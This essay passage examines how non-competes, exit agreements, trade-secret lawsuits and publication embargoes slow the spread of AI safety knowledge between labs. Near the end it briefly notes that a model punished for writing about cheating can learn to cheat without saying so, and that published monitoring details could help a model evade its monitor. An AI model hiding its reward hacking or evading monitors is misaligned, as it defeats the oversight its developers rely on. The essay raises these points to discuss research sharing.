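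### DeepMind's clauses

Nolan describes how DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, on full salary. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* adds that the clauses especially affect people on key projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers get a full year of garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly complained about the rules in 2025. Google told Business Insider that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

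Waiting a year between labs can leave a researcher out of date. Suppose an interpretability researcher had left DeepMind in August 2024, just after it released a large collection of sparse autoencoders, and had waited 12 months to join a rival. DeepMind published its disappointing tests of the technique in the seventh month of her wait. She could have read about them, but she would have started her new job with a year-old sense of what worked and no recent practice on a frontier model. Her old team would have gained little from the delay either, since people on garden leave don't stay to train their successors.

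It is unclear how many safety researchers have non-compete clauses. Those who do might find it easier to move to a university or government institute than to another lab, if their contract only rules out working for competitors. Garden leave would delay either move.

DeepMind has also slowed publication, the other route by which its knowledge reaches rivals. Fortune (2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a tougher internal review for papers, along with its six-month embargo on some of them. If a researcher leaves just after finishing an embargoed paper, other labs may have to wait months for both the paper and the researcher. Researchers at Zeki Data think the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about publishing. The company's balance of arrivals and departures worsened over the same period, though that could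 have many causes.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

California differs from other states in too many ways for a simple comparison to show what non-competes do. Michigan provides better evidence because it began to enforce them by mistake. In March 1985 its legislature replaced several old competition laws, including one that had banned non-competes since 1905. One lawyer who practised there at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it," and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned the ban.

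*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) measured the effect using difference-in-differences. The study covered 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that still did not enforce non-competes. It followed their patents until 2006 and counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer in the same state.

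The rate of moves among Michigan inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. It fell by a further 12.4% for inventors who were one standard deviation more specialised than average, and by a further 11.0% for those whose work drew on their own employer's patents one standard deviation more than average. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since Marx and Fleming later summarised the published study as finding an overall drop of 8.1%.

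Inventors changed jobs more often everywhere, including in Michigan, but the increase there was smaller. The study also misses anyone who stopped patenting after a move. Enforcement later weakened, too. The same lawyer rated Michigan's willingness to enforce non-competes at 1 out of 10 before the law changed, 8 just after, and between 4 and 6 once judges had grown tired of the cases.

The result for specialists is the most relevant to AI safety. A good programmer can find work in an industry that doesn't compete with her last employer, but few employers need someone who can interpret frontier models, and most of those compete directly with each other. If California enforced non-competes, safety researchers would probably have found it much harder to gather at Anthropic.

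Non-competes can also push people out of a field. Marx interviewed 52 inventors in speech recognition, and a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs had left the industry. None of them had been sued, so the fear of a lawsuit was enough to make them leave. Some who stayed hid their new employer from former colleagues, and one engineer lost touch with many people as a result. Such secrecy would weaken the friendships through which an old employer can keep learning from people who have left.

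*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) studied legal changes across the United States from 1991 to 2014. The average change that made non-competes easier to enforce reduced a state's citation-weighted patents by 16 to 18%. The effect was twice as large for patents that cited other American companies' work as for patents that did not. This fits the evidence that companies use a scientist's ideas much more after hiring her.

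Johnson and colleagues also found fewer patents in drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can copy a product by examining it. This suggests that companies were not simply keeping more inventions secret. Companies did invest more in research when their staff could not easily leave, as defenders of non-competes usually argue, but they still produced fewer patents.

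### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement term can stop a researcher who moves to another lab from explaining why she left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family had.

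Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do this. Later that month OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and released former employees from them, except where they were mutual. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included such terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

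These agreements make the early record of departures harder to interpret, because some people who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 may have had complaints they could not afford to make. But Leike criticised the company publicly several days before it withdrew the terms. Former staff can now say that a lab's safety work is inadequate, but they must still protect confidential information, so they often can't give the technical details that would let others check.

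### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Companies in California can't use non-competes, so they rely more on trade-secret law. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired away xAI's staff and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) adds that xAI had alleged no facts showing that the recruits used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

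The second version of xAI's lawsuit focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Lin dismissed that too on 15 June and did not let xAI refile. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she found that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

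The decision partly protects the conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads. A lab can ask a recruit what she worked on without automatically becoming liable for what she says. But Lin ruled only on what xAI had alleged, and a company with evidence that a rival had used its code might well win.

The recruit is in a weaker position than the lab. xAI sued Li separately, and the law firm Beck Reed Riden described a parallel criminal investigation by the FBI in February. A careful safety researcher who hears about such cases may tell her new colleagues less than the law allows, even about a failed experiment they are about to repeat.

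### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple. The company, named after its purpose (Hetzner, 2024), said it would improve its models as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without the distraction of regular product releases.

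Two years later, SSI had raised more than $7 billion but had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August 2026 an investor said SSI would launch its first model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Globes also repeated speculation that the model could keep learning by updating its own weights as it read. No public launch or research paper seems to have followed by early December.

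The research Sutskever took from OpenAI appears to have survived at SSI, although publications alone would suggest it had been lost. SSI has more than 50 employees, and in July it announced a large investment from the chipmaker Nvidia. The announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), says that SSI has spent two years "quietly advancing a new research direction" towards powerful and well-aligned AI. Sutskever said the research was ready to scale up.

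Nvidia invested after seeing some of this secret work, which is good evidence that SSI has been doing serious research but much weaker evidence about safety. Nvidia is a good judge of whether a model could be commercially valuable, and it may recover much of its money by selling chips to SSI. Outsiders can't tell whether SSI is continuing the Superalignment agenda, has replaced it with something better, or is mostly making models more capable, and other labs can't yet use its work.

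### When secrecy is worth the cost

Some findings are too dangerous to publish straight away. On 2 December 2026 the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #87*. Publishing the details before anyone could replace those systems would help attackers. Safety research can carry a similar risk. A full description of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitor, and a future model might learn to evade it too if the description ended up in its training data.

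The commercial argument is weaker but has some merit. A good alignment method can also improve a product, as RLHF did. A company might spend less on alignment research if it could never keep such an advantage to itself.

But labs that don't know about a safety problem may repeat it. OpenAI's finding that punishing a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it was useful to any company training a reasoning model, and revealed little confidential information. DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders probably saved other teams months of work. Delaying these results by six months would have done more harm than delaying a theoretical paper on debate, because companies could have trained several models in the meantime.

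Confidentiality is hardest to handle when a safety warning would reveal a commercial secret. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, explaining the problem fully may require revealing the design. The company could still publish how much monitorability fell and the test that detected the drop, which would let other labs check their own models. It could also give the details to rivals in confidence.

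Companies probably keep more secret than is best for the field. Johnson and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Krishna Dasaratha in which firms put too much effort into protecting their ideas and too little into learning from others, so they all innovate less. Johnson and colleagues' results on non-competes fit that model. This excess secrecy may be greater for safety methods, because the company bears the whole commercial cost of publishing while much of the benefit goes to other companies' users and the public.
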